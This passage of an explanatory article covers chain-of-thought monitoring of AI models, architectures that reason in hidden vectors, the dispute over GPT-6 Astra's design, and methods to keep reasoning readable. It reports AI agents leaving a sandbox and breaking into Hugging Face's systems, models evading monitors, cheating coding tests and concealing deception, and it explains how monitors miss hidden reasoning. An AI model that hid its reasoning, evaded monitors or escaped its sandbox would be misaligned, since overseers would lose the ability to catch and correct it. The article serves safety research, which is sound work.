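2. It has to write down part of that reasoning.
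3. The monitor will recognise the harmful part.
4. Someone will intervene in time.

The second step fails if a model no longer needs to write out its reasoning. To support this step, a developer has to test the model on the dangerous task itself without a chain of thought, because ability without one varies so much between tasks. Astra's results in mathematics, for example, don't show how well it could plan the theft of its own weights. The developer would also have to repeat the test for every new model, since the next release might succeed even if the current one falls far short. A monitor can at least see when a chain is missing or very short, so a system could refuse to carry out a risky action without enough reasoning to check. However, a model could respond by writing reasoning that has little to do with the action.

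Uninformative text breaks the third step, and it is harder to notice because the record looks normal. Proof that the model needs its chain doesn't help much here, because a model can write all the arithmetic it needs and still give a false source for the numbers, as the dream about multiplying 8 by 2 showed. The developer needs tests in which the model is known to have misbehaved, an account of whether training penalised the text, and evidence that the monitor does better with the chain than without it. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue, which is when this step matters most.

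The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends treating the chain of thought as one important layer of defence among several. How much the layers add depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they have the same blind spots. AISI's worry about models from the same family applies directly here.

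Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that first checks activations, then has other models review the reasoning and tool use, and can send a full transcript to an investigating agent. When OpenAI replayed the record of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging evidence for the fourth step, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran the test. In a live case in September, the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither result shows how much the chain of thought contributed.

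Outsiders can check little of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to give third parties access to chains of thought and to publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how much monitoring detects, and how much reading the chain improves monitoring. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four. OpenAI has written that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo points out that the company didn't explain how it might define that limit.

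## Can models be built to reason without words?

A monitor can read a model's reasoning only because the model sends results from its late layers back to its early layers as words. Researchers have built language models that send these results back in other forms. Some write almost no reasoning, while others write words and pass hidden results back alongside them.

| Design | What passes from one step to the next |
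|---|---|
| Coconut | The vector from the top layer, in place of a token |
| Soft thinking | A weighted mixture of ordinary tokens |
| Looped transformer | The output of a block of layers, which goes back into the same block before the model emits a token |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | An ordinary token and the vector from the top layer |
| Abstract CoT | Invented tokens with no human meaning |
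| Text diffusion | A draft of many tokens, sometimes with vectors as well |

### Coconut: the last vector becomes the next input

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After reading the question, the model feeds the vector from its top layer, which would normally be used to compute the probabilities for the next token, directly back in as its next input. It does this a fixed number of times, then returns to ordinary text for the answer.

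The model first learns from written solutions. In the next stage, training replaces the first written step with one or two latent steps, which are vectors instead of words. Later stages replace more written steps until none are left. Training favours vectors that help the model predict the text that follows, but doesn't otherwise specify what they should contain.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and included versions that left out one part of the method:

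| How the model learned to answer | School mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed text | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| From questions and answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

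The logic puzzles require the model to find a path through a web of statements about imaginary creatures. Coconut beat written reasoning by nearly 20 points on these puzzles, but so did the version with pause tokens, filler that carries no results. The gain therefore came almost entirely from removing the written steps gradually. In mathematics, the vectors added ten points over pause tokens, but written reasoning still scored almost nine points higher than Coconut.

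Hao and colleagues argue that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can search them in parallel. To test this, they interrupted the latent reasoning and made the model continue in words. In one puzzle, the leading candidate after the first latent step had a probability of 33%. After the second, a candidate on a different branch had 87%. The first step had not fixed the branch, as it would have in a model that writes out each step. But any language model spreads its probabilities when it is uncertain, so this is only weak evidence of a parallel search.

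The CODI method trains a model to match its hidden states to those of a teacher that writes out the steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) ran CODI and Coconut on models with up to 4 billion parameters, somewhat larger than those used in earlier work.

### Soft thinking: a mixture of tokens

Soft thinking works on existing models without any training. Instead of picking one token, the model feeds back an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

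next input = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + *p*₃*e*₃ + …

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*, and *eᵢ* is its vector. If the model gives "add" 60% and "multiply" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply". *Soft Thinking* (2025) reports that this method lets a model explore several lines of reasoning in parallel, and that it improved accuracy in mathematics and coding while shortening the output.

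A team at Baidu got different results. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, compared soft thinking with ordinary decoding on three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. These are the average scores over eight benchmarks:

| Model | Token sampled at random by probability | Always the likeliest token | Soft thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
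| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 80.1% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% |

To find out why, they recorded nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ. At each step, they compared the model's prediction after the full mixture with its predictions after only the most likely token and after only the second most likely. The prediction after the mixture was almost the same as the one after the most likely token, and often completely different from the one after the second most likely.

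They also mixed pairs of tokens that led in different directions, weighting one token 60% and the other 40%. Both directions were visible in the first two or three layers, but the more likely one then dominated. When Anthropic blended country names in experiments on Claude, the activations similarly settled on one country or the other.

Under soft thinking, a model mostly follows its most likely token at every step, which tends to produce generic and repetitive text. Wu and colleagues improved the results by adding random noise to the mixture of tokens, so that a less likely token sometimes dominates. This restores some of the randomness of ordinary sampling.

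All three models had learned only from single tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can't learn to follow two paths. But *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train models in soft thinking, notes that a model's reasoning may degrade or repeat itself when the mixtures of tokens are unlike those it usually receives.

### Looped transformers: the same layers again

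A looped transformer gets extra depth by running some of its layers several times before it emits a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn, on about 800 billion tokens. Of its eight layers, two take in the text, four repeat, and two turn the result into probabilities. When the four repeating layers run 32 times, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

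The block starts with random numbers. In each round it receives its own previous output together with the encoded text, so the question isn't lost. During training, the researchers varied the number of rounds at random, averaging about 32, so that the model would work with few rounds or many.

On school mathematics problems, Huginn scored essentially zero with one round and 35% to 42% with 32 rounds, depending on how strict the marking was. It needed only eight rounds on an easier test of everyday sentence completion. The researchers also trained a twin that ran the block once. After both had trained on 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 9% to 10% of the mathematics problems and its twin solved about 2%.

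That comparison shows that the extra rounds help, but not that looping is a better use of computation than adding ordinary layers, because the looped model used far more computation per token. Huginn took about as much computation to train as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. It roughly matched the first version of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and was well behind OLMo 2, which was trained on far more text and solved 62% to 66% of the same mathematics problems.

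Huginn still writes words, and the mathematics scores above come from prompts that included written reasoning. The loop adds hidden computation between the words, and the text doesn't show how much. When Geiping and colleagues let the model stop as soon as its prediction settled, it took an average of 3.5 more rounds of the loop per token on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

They also tried starting the block from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers, which saved one or two rounds. This change matters for monitoring because it lets the model carry information through a whole response without putting it in the text.

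### Full-bandwidth transformers: words and vectors together

The full-bandwidth transformer that Wang and colleagues proposed has such a path by design. It writes an ordinary token at every step, but also sends the top layer's vector back to the bottom. The two combine in the next input:

next input = (*W*ᴴ*h*) ⊙ σ(*W*ᴳ*e*)

Here *h* is the hidden vector from the top layer, *e* is the vector of the token just written, and *W*ᴴ and *W*ᴳ are tables of learned weights. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The token therefore scales down each number in the hidden vector by a separate amount, while the hidden vector supplies most of the content. This step adds less than 1% to the computation per generated token.

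The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. These are the results after further training to follow instructions, for the version that used 1.5 times the usual computation:

| Test | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth model, feedback off | Full-bandwidth model, feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 73.1% |
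| Competition mathematics | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 48.8% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Coding (MBPP) | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 42.3% |

With the feedback off, the model did about as well as an ordinary one trained on the same text, so the gains came from the feedback and not just from the extra training. In the last column, the model also read the prompt a second time with feedback.

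Before that further training, the model often wrote shorter solutions with the feedback on, which is consistent with the vectors holding results it would otherwise have written down. The effect was weaker after the training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the written examples, which came from ordinary step-by-step reasoning, taught the model to spell everything out again. If so, a chain of thought could look complete partly because the model is imitating complete ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their design has limitations, including that it makes monitoring harder, and suggest tools that read the hidden states directly.

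A successor, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), also passes on the outputs of individual parts of each layer, so more information can bypass the text.

### Abstract CoT: tokens without human meaning

In Abstract CoT, a model reasons in tokens that have no ordinary meaning. Results from later layers can still return to the early layers only through tokens, so the method breaks only the necessity argument's premise about readable language. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens to existing models, including Qwen3 8B. Before answering, a model writes a sequence of up to 128 tokens drawn from these 64.

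The new tokens start out meaningless, so the researchers first trained the model to use them. They gave it a question, a written solution, a string of random new tokens and the answer, and blocked the answer from attending to the written solution. Information from the solution could reach the answer only through the positions of the new tokens. They then trained the model to write such strings from the question alone. After three rounds of this preparation, they used reinforcement learning to reward strings that led to good answers.

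| Version of Qwen3 8B | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Trained to reason in words, with reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| Trained to do without written steps, by removing them gradually | 88.6% | 169 |
| Abstract CoT, preparation only | 88.0% | 173 |
| Abstract CoT, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
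| Abstract CoT, both | 90.8% | 144 |

The full method came within two points of written reasoning while using less than a tenth of the tokens. But before reinforcement learning, the abstract tokens did no better than removing the written steps without replacing them. The table doesn't include a version that combines gradual removal with reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much the abstract tokens contribute.

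They do carry some information, though nobody has worked out what any of them means. In a separate test, shuffling them lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%. During reinforcement learning, one of them became much more common than the rest, and the pattern of their frequencies came to resemble that of words in a human language.

On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, the model scored 24.4%, compared with 25.6% for written reasoning. However, its output averaged 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of these can be abstract, so on average more than 3,300 were ordinary text. The model probably still worked out the hard problems in words, but did so in the part of the output that counts as its answer. The comparison also leaves out Qwen3's own thinking mode, which the researchers switched off.

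### Text diffusion: many words at once

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from its 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, drafts text in blocks of 256 tokens. Each block begins as random tokens. In each pass, every position can attend to every other position in the block, including later ones. The model keeps the tokens predicted with high confidence and replaces the others with random ones for the next pass. Once the block settles, it becomes part of the prompt for the next block.

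The vectors that DiffusionGemma passes along with its tokens are probability-weighted mixtures of token vectors, as in soft thinking. They let the model keep a second or third candidate that the visible draft doesn't show.

Engels and colleagues found that the model did as well as before when they reduced each vector to a few candidate tokens. They then examined the candidates on 800 prompts from real users. Among candidates with a probability above 3%, more than 85% matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one, even in the first passes. The vectors therefore contained mostly guesses about the text. The eight most likely candidates often included unrelated tokens, especially in late passes, when the model gave nearly all the probability to its top candidate. These unrelated tokens may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning.

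The model was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and to give the answer before the reasoning. Its draft initially had 9, which would be right if 400 itself counted. Three passes later, after filling in the reasoning below, the model changed the answer to 8. In the final text, the reasoning looks like a justification added after the answer, but the drafts show that it helped produce the answer.

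In another test, the model had to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The result depended on the 3, but the final text didn't include it, so a monitor would have to read the intermediate drafts to find it.

Even the drafts were sometimes hard to interpret. Early in the squares problem, the model held two versions of the same sentence, one with a two-digit answer and one with a single-digit answer, and the extra digit moved every later word by one place. A reader can see several candidates at each position but can't tell which belong together. So far, Engels and colleagues have seen this only with differences in spacing, not with two different ideas.

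DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on the monitorability tests that OpenAI released, partly because DiffusionGemma writes long answers in many blocks and reasons in ordinary text from one block to the next, like other language models. The result is weaker evidence about what a model could hide within a single block, and it may not hold for diffusion models trained differently.

### The costs of leaving words behind

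Looped transformers date back to at least 2018, yet most leading models still reason in words. One reason is that latent steps can't be trained in parallel, as the tokens in an ordinary transformer can, because each latent vector doesn't exist until the model has computed it. Coconut therefore needs *n* + 1 sequential passes to train on *n* latent steps.

The full-bandwidth transformer gets around most of this with an approximation. In the first pass, the model processes the text as usual. In the second, each position also receives the top vector that the first pass computed for the position before it, and all positions again run at once. Each further pass extends the hidden path by one token. In practice the vectors hardly changed after the third pass, although Wang and colleagues don't know why. They used one pass for 75% of the training batches, two for 22% and three for 3%, which gives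 an average of

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 passes.

The hidden path required 28% more computation in training, or 50% more in the version that produced the results above. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), which studies the same kind of model, notes that the model also has to run the extra passes whenever it reads a prompt, but generating each token takes no more computation than usual.

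Looped models can also be unstable to train, because repeating the same operation can amplify a small fault. In the first attempt to train Huginn, the vectors for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop and did no better with 32 rounds than with one. The third attempt succeeded with a different method of rescaling activations and a much lower learning rate.

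Full-bandwidth models trained only on one-pass and two-pass batches also became unstable when the feedback ran longer than in training. Adding the 3% of three-pass batches kept a model stable even over 1,000 passes, but training failed in some runs with fewer extra passes. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) instead stabilises its looped model with a gate biased towards leaving the state unchanged.

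The hardest drawback to avoid is the lack of human examples. Pretraining text is full of people reasoning in words but contains no examples of reasoning in vectors or invented tokens. Coconut and Abstract CoT both relied on written solutions during training, and without them neither did better than a model that didn't use the method. Engels and colleagues describe reasoning in language as a strong local optimum, meaning that small changes away from it make a model worse, so a developer would have to work hard to reach something better.

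Looped and full-bandwidth models largely avoid this problem because they still learn to predict ordinary text, and the hidden path develops alongside the words. The 2026 results suggest that the drawbacks of these designs are shrinking, but there is much weaker evidence of this for designs that replace words altogether.

Even the full-bandwidth results come from 1-billion-parameter models trained without reinforcement learning, which is central to today's reasoning models. Reinforcement learning often requires computing the probability that an updated version of the model assigns to a finished response. With feedback, this probability depends on hidden vectors that the updated model has to recompute one token at a time. Wang and colleagues found that a few parallel passes approximate it well, but they haven't yet trained a model this way.

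### The dispute over Astra's architecture

In September 2026, a dispute began over whether OpenAI had already built a hidden loop into a leading model. According to Gizmodo, the news site The Information reported on 1 September that OpenAI had developed GPT-6 Astra partly with a technique that can make a model more capable but obscure its reasoning. Two days later, Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth, or looped transformers, and said it applied to part of the model. According to Tech Brew, the amount of looping is reportedly still limited.

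Fortune also reported that safety experts feared the change could hasten the day when people can no longer monitor what AI agents are thinking. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) made a stronger claim in its headline and linked the model to "neuralese", which means reasoning in dense vectors instead of words. But a looped model can still write its reasoning in ordinary language, as Huginn does, while the loop lets it compute for longer before each word.

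OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on 2 September that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting" (TNW, 2026). There had also been reports that OpenAI limited what people could see of the model's outputs in order to improve its capabilities. TNW noted on 5 September that the company had not confirmed this.

Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's could be true even if Astra loops through some of its layers. A model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them twice has a path of 80 layers, a third longer than it would be without the loop. Neither his comparison nor the press descriptions of recurrent depth show whether Astra also passes hidden states from one token to the next, as a full-bandwidth transformer does.

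Each round of looping takes as much computation as running the same number of ordinary layers, so looping alone doesn't reduce the computation used per prompt, although Fortune presents it as a way to do so. Looping does save memory, because the rounds share their weights, and it could save computation if the model then needed fewer words. Fewer words would also leave monitors with less to read.

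OpenAI acknowledges that Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Pachocki has written that the company's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Tech Brew reports that he attributes this partly to models getting better at manipulating how they put their thoughts into words, and that OpenAI calls preserving such monitoring "a core goal" of its research.

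People disagree about how much the architecture contributes to the decline. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed it to the models' greater intelligence, but the company's November study found that changes in architecture can also contribute. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls the decline alarming but argues that some critics overstate the significance of recurrent depth. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear.

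Making the same comparison for Astra that Geiping and colleagues made for Huginn would help settle this. It would require a version of Astra trained on the same data without the loop, which only OpenAI could build.

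## How can designers keep reasoning readable?

Latent reasoning is appealing partly because a vector can hold several possibilities at once, while a chain of thought has to write them out one at a time. But a model can get some parallelism while keeping its reasoning in words by writing several lines of text at once. Designers can also read the activations directly, limit how much hidden computation they build into a model, or train it to write more informative chains of thought.

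### Several streams of text at once

An ordinary chat model has to alternate between reading, thinking and answering because all three share one sequence of text. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each activity its own stream. The text becomes a table with a column for each stream and a row for each forward pass. In every pass, the model predicts the next token of all output streams, and a dash means that a stream adds no text in that pass.

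In one illustration, a user types that they have mixed bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. While the user is still typing, the model identifies toxic chloramine gas in its thinking column and interrupts with "STOP" in its answer column. An ordinary chat model would wait for the end of the message.

The attention pattern follows one rule. A token at position *t* in any stream can attend to position τ in any stream if

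τ < *t*.

In row 50, each stream can therefore use rows 1 to 49 of every stream, but not the other streams' tokens in row 50. The training layout lets a little information leak within a row, which Su and colleagues consider harmless. Each stream has its own position numbering, starting from zero, and a learned vector marks which stream a token belongs to.

People rarely write several things at once, so there is little natural text to train on. Su and colleagues used advanced language models to convert existing text into streams or to write new conversations directly as tables. Writing a table row by row prevents a stream from using words that another stream hasn't written yet. They then fine-tuned existing models to predict the next token in each stream.

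This design keeps the longest hidden run of computation at one forward pass, because results still return to the bottom layer only as tokens. The extra streams don't add serial steps. Ten streams of 100 tokens each hold 1,000 tokens, but the model produces them in only 100 passes. For this reason, Su and colleagues expect less benefit on sequential tasks such as writing proofs.

They first tested whether a model could start solving a problem while still reading it. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, compared with the same model trained on a single stream:

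| Test | Accuracy, one stream | Accuracy, parallel streams | Reduction in delay | Reduction in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.4% | 88.9% | 28% | 35% |
| Competition mathematics | 60.8% | 64.0% | 42% | 46% |
| Logic | 62.0% | 63.6% | 19% | 36% |
| Reading comprehension | 75.1% | 74.7% | 43% | 65% |

The parallel version remained accurate, but it also wrote much less, so shorter output could explain the whole gain in speed. A second experiment is better evidence for parallelism. One stream solved logic problems while another checked the solution as it appeared. This setup was about as accurate as a model that wrote a solution and then reviewed it (65.6% against 65.2%), and its delay was 41% shorter, although it used only 11% fewer tokens in total.

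Multiverse, an earlier system, splits a written chain of reasoning into branches and merges them later. As Su and colleagues describe it, each branch has access to the text before the split but not to the text being generated in the other branches. The model also has to learn when to branch and merge, which it doesn't need to do when the streams are fixed.

### Can anyone follow ten streams?

To test monitorability, Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 3,864 synthetic conversations with ten streams: one for input, one for the answer and eight for internal thinking, each with an assigned role. They did the same with the smaller Qwen3-8B. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the results:

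| What the judge looked for | 8B model, before → after | 27B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning discusses possible monitoring | 37% → 84% | 90% → 96% |
| Only the reasoning shows this awareness, not the answer | 37% → 58% | 78% → 74% |
| The monitor correctly classifies covert behaviour | 30% → 43% | 26% → 44% |
| The reasoning raises a concern that the answer omits | 7% → 42% | 6% → 44% |

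Su and colleagues report improvement on all four measures, but one measure fell slightly for the larger model. The monitor still misclassified more than half of the covert behaviour, and the uncertainty ranges before and after training overlap for both models.

The last measure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. If a user describes a worrying symptom and the model's streams mention a doctor but its answer doesn't, the model scores a point. It scores nothing if the answer warns the user. The rise from 6% to 44% therefore shows that the streams contain concerns a monitor could use, but not that the answers improved.

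The fine-tuning may also have taught the models to write worried remarks in the columns reserved for them, as the training conversations did. Su and colleagues say the internal streams are not decorative, because an outside reader can learn from them, but this doesn't show that the models' answers depend on the streams. To test that, one would have to change a remark in a thinking stream and see whether the answer changes.

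Separate branches like those in Multiverse are fairly easy to read, since each is an ordinary text until the merge. Ten interacting streams are harder to read because each can influence the nine others, which makes 90 possible directions of influence at every step. If the streams are laid out as columns, someone reading one column at a time will miss what the others contained when the model wrote each word, and someone reading row by row has to follow ten unfinished sentences at once.

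The words may not show these influences either. Streams can attend to one another's keys and values, so hidden information can pass between columns, although it can't return to lower layers without a token. A language model can at least take in the whole table. These tests used a language model as the reader, so they don't show how well a person would follow it.

Using several streams modestly reduces the problem raised by the mismatch argument, because the model no longer has to put everything it expresses into a single order. But ten streams are still far fewer than the paths inside the network, and someone has to choose what goes in them.

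### Rewarding chains that predict the output

Training can also change what a model writes in a single stream. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) observe in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that ordinary training shapes a chain to help the model get a good result, while a monitor later uses the same text for a different purpose. They add a training stage that rewards chains for being informative about the model's own output.

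Their measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With *X* for the prompt, *Z* for the chain and *O* for the output,

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*O* | *X*) − *H*(*O* | *X*, *Z*)

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. The uncertainty is one bit. If the chain always settles which answer will follow, the mutual information is also one bit. If the model writes the same vague paragraph in both cases, it is zero.

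To estimate this, Anwar and colleagues sample several chains and outputs for the same prompt. They then calculate how likely the model would be to give each output after each of the chains:

reward = (1 / output length) × log [*p*(output given its own chain) / average *p*(output given each chain)]

Suppose there are four chains, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.3, or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero.

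The reward is capped for very informative chains, so training concentrates on the uninformative ones. A penalty limits how much the model can change which output follows a given chain. Without it, a model could raise its reward by inventing a private code, such as writing "blue" whenever it was about to cheat. The method needs no labels or monitor, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor looks for.

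Anwar and colleagues tried this on three models whose chains they had deliberately made less useful:

| How they degraded the chain | Before the new training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B for short chains | Score of 3.48 out of 4 on science questions, down from 3.79 | Regained 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor | Monitor caught 1.4% of cheating | Monitor caught 37.4% |
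| Trained GPT-OSS-120B on documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor | Monitor caught 39.5% of deceptive replies | Monitor caught 93.1% |

The scores in the first row are a language model's ratings of how complete and legible each chain was. The recovery was smaller on kinds of question not used in the training. On competition mathematics, it was only 24% of the loss.

In the coding experiment, cheating fell from 86.3% of programs to 26.6%, and the share that truly worked rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Cheating that the monitor missed fell from about 85% of programs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less rather than because detection improved. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement. They contrast it with revelation, in which a model behaves as before but writes down what it is doing. They swapped chains of thought between the old and new models and found that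 the new model mainly wrote chains that would have led the old model to write correct code too.

Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but also flagged 20.1% of the honest programs, compared with 3.9% with the penalty. This version scores higher on OpenAI's g-mean² measure, at about 0.44 against 0.36. But it produced working programs only 20.7% of the time, and a developer who has to investigate every alarm might well prefer the version with the penalty.

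The third experiment also shows how easily the model learned to conceal its strategy in its chain of thought. The training documents described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown, but they contained no examples of concealed reasoning, and nothing in that training rewarded or punished the chain. After the new training, the model denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant replies, down from 55.6%.

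### Informative is weaker than faithful

Anwar and colleagues say they are studying whether a chain of thought contains usable evidence of what a model will do. This is a weaker property than fully explaining why the model does it. For example, a one-sided argument for option A predicts answer A very well, so it scores highly on mutual information even if the model wrote it only because a professor in the prompt favoured A.

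If the hint works every time, the chain gets no reward, even for mentioning the professor, because the prompt alone determines the answer and leaves no uncertainty for the chain to reduce. The method rewards a chain for distinguishing between things the model might do, so it doesn't directly reward naming a cause that is always present.

For evidence of whether the model uses what it writes, they also looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. On science questions, the share of chains with at least one such passage rose from 37% to 42% for the model trained to write short chains, and from 42% to at most 46% for the original model. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and more than half of the chains still had no such passage. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the chains also became about twice as long.

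*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can also raise monitorability. The increase was associated with narrower, more predictable responses. However, more monitorable models often attended less to their reasoning when writing the answer. Attention is only a rough guide to influence, but this finding is another reason not to assume that a predictable chain of reasoning caused the answer.

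OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought, because such pressure might make them less informative. Anwar and colleagues applied that kind of pressure, though without using a monitor's verdict. After adjusting for length, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its chain on science questions. They have yet to show that the method's gains survive later training, or that it works on failures that arise on their own in more capable agents.

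### Reading the activations themselves

If the words are unreliable, a monitor can look at the activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

To train a probe, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as reasoning that led to safe and unsafe replies, and adjust the probe's weights until its score separates the labelled groups. Probes take very little computation, so they are suitable for a first check. OpenAI's layered monitoring system uses them this way, and Business Today reports that the company now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs.

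Anwar and colleagues compared a probe of a model's activations with two language models that read the question and part of the chain. On a set of harmful requests, the probe predicted whether the reply would be safe with 71% balanced accuracy, compared with 61% and 64% for the readers. After the researchers' training stage, the probe reached 80% and the readers 70% and 75%, so the chains and the activations both became more informative.

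But a probe learns from labelled examples of the problem it is supposed to find, so a developer can't train one to detect misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. A chain of thought can reveal such misbehaviour, which Anwar and colleagues count as one of the main attractions of written reasoning.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented in May 2026, are meant to give activations some of the same openness. One part of the system turns an activation into text. Another part has to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The check is how close the rebuilt vector ĥ comes to the original *h*:

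error = (*h*₁ − ĥ₁)² + (*h*₂ − ĥ₂)² + …

If the activation represents a plan to end a line with "light", the description "poetry" should give a worse reconstruction than "about to rhyme with night". Nobody has to write labels in advance, because the reconstruction is compared with the original activation.

A small reconstruction error shows that the text preserved information, but not that a person will interpret the text correctly. The two parts could come to share a code, in which the choice between two synonyms carries a fact that neither word expresses. The text could also include a false detail that does not harm the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the text before rebuilding the activation is a useful test for a shared code. If the error rises sharply although the meaning is the same, some of the information was in the wording.

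This possibility matters for Redwood Research's definition of readable reasoning, which excludes text from autoencoders that training has strongly optimised to carry information about activations. The rule is meant to stop a developer from taking a model that reasons in vectors, turning each vector into words and back between steps, and claiming that the model reasons in language. The resulting text would look like a chain of thought, but its tokens would be a code for hidden states.

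An autoencoder used only for inspection has a different weakness. The model doesn't need the autoencoder's description for anything, so the necessity argument gives no reason to expect the description to contain the important information.

Models also produce far too many activations to read them all. A 28-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens produces 28,000, even counting only one per layer and position, so someone has to choose which to describe. AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, which is a good reason to use these tools alongside written reasoning for now.

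### Disclosing depth and testing models

A developer could adopt all of these methods and still build a model with a thousand times more hidden computation. Some researchers therefore want companies to disclose opaque serial depth. Redwood Research points out that a company can easily estimate this number before training, when it can still choose another design.

Some looped models can run a variable number of rounds, so Redwood Research considers the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure to disclose. It also suggests that companies say whether they trained a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one, because the shallow model might inherit some of the deep model's dangers.

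Companies worried about trade secrets could publish such figures as rounded multiples of an open model's depth, which would reveal little about a design. A more serious objection is that depth is a poor proxy for monitorability, because it doesn't change when training makes a chain of thought misleading or teaches the model to do more in each pass. Redwood Research accepts this and presents depth as an addition to measurements of monitorability and of capability without chain of thought.

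Testing what a model can do without a chain of thought avoids that problem, because it measures the trained model. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which GPT-6 Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without one were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of a set of tasks, odds of 1 to 4, Astra would solve about 68%. An outside tester can find such a jump without knowing the model's architecture.

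The disadvantage is that by the time a finished model fails the test, the developer has paid for its training and has a strong reason to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, which would give an earlier warning, and that its requirements slow down releases. But the company hasn't published a result that would stop a release, and the estimates are uncertain enough to argue over. Astra's no-CoT horizon, for instance, could be between 8 minutes and an hour.

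### Holding back from hidden reasoning

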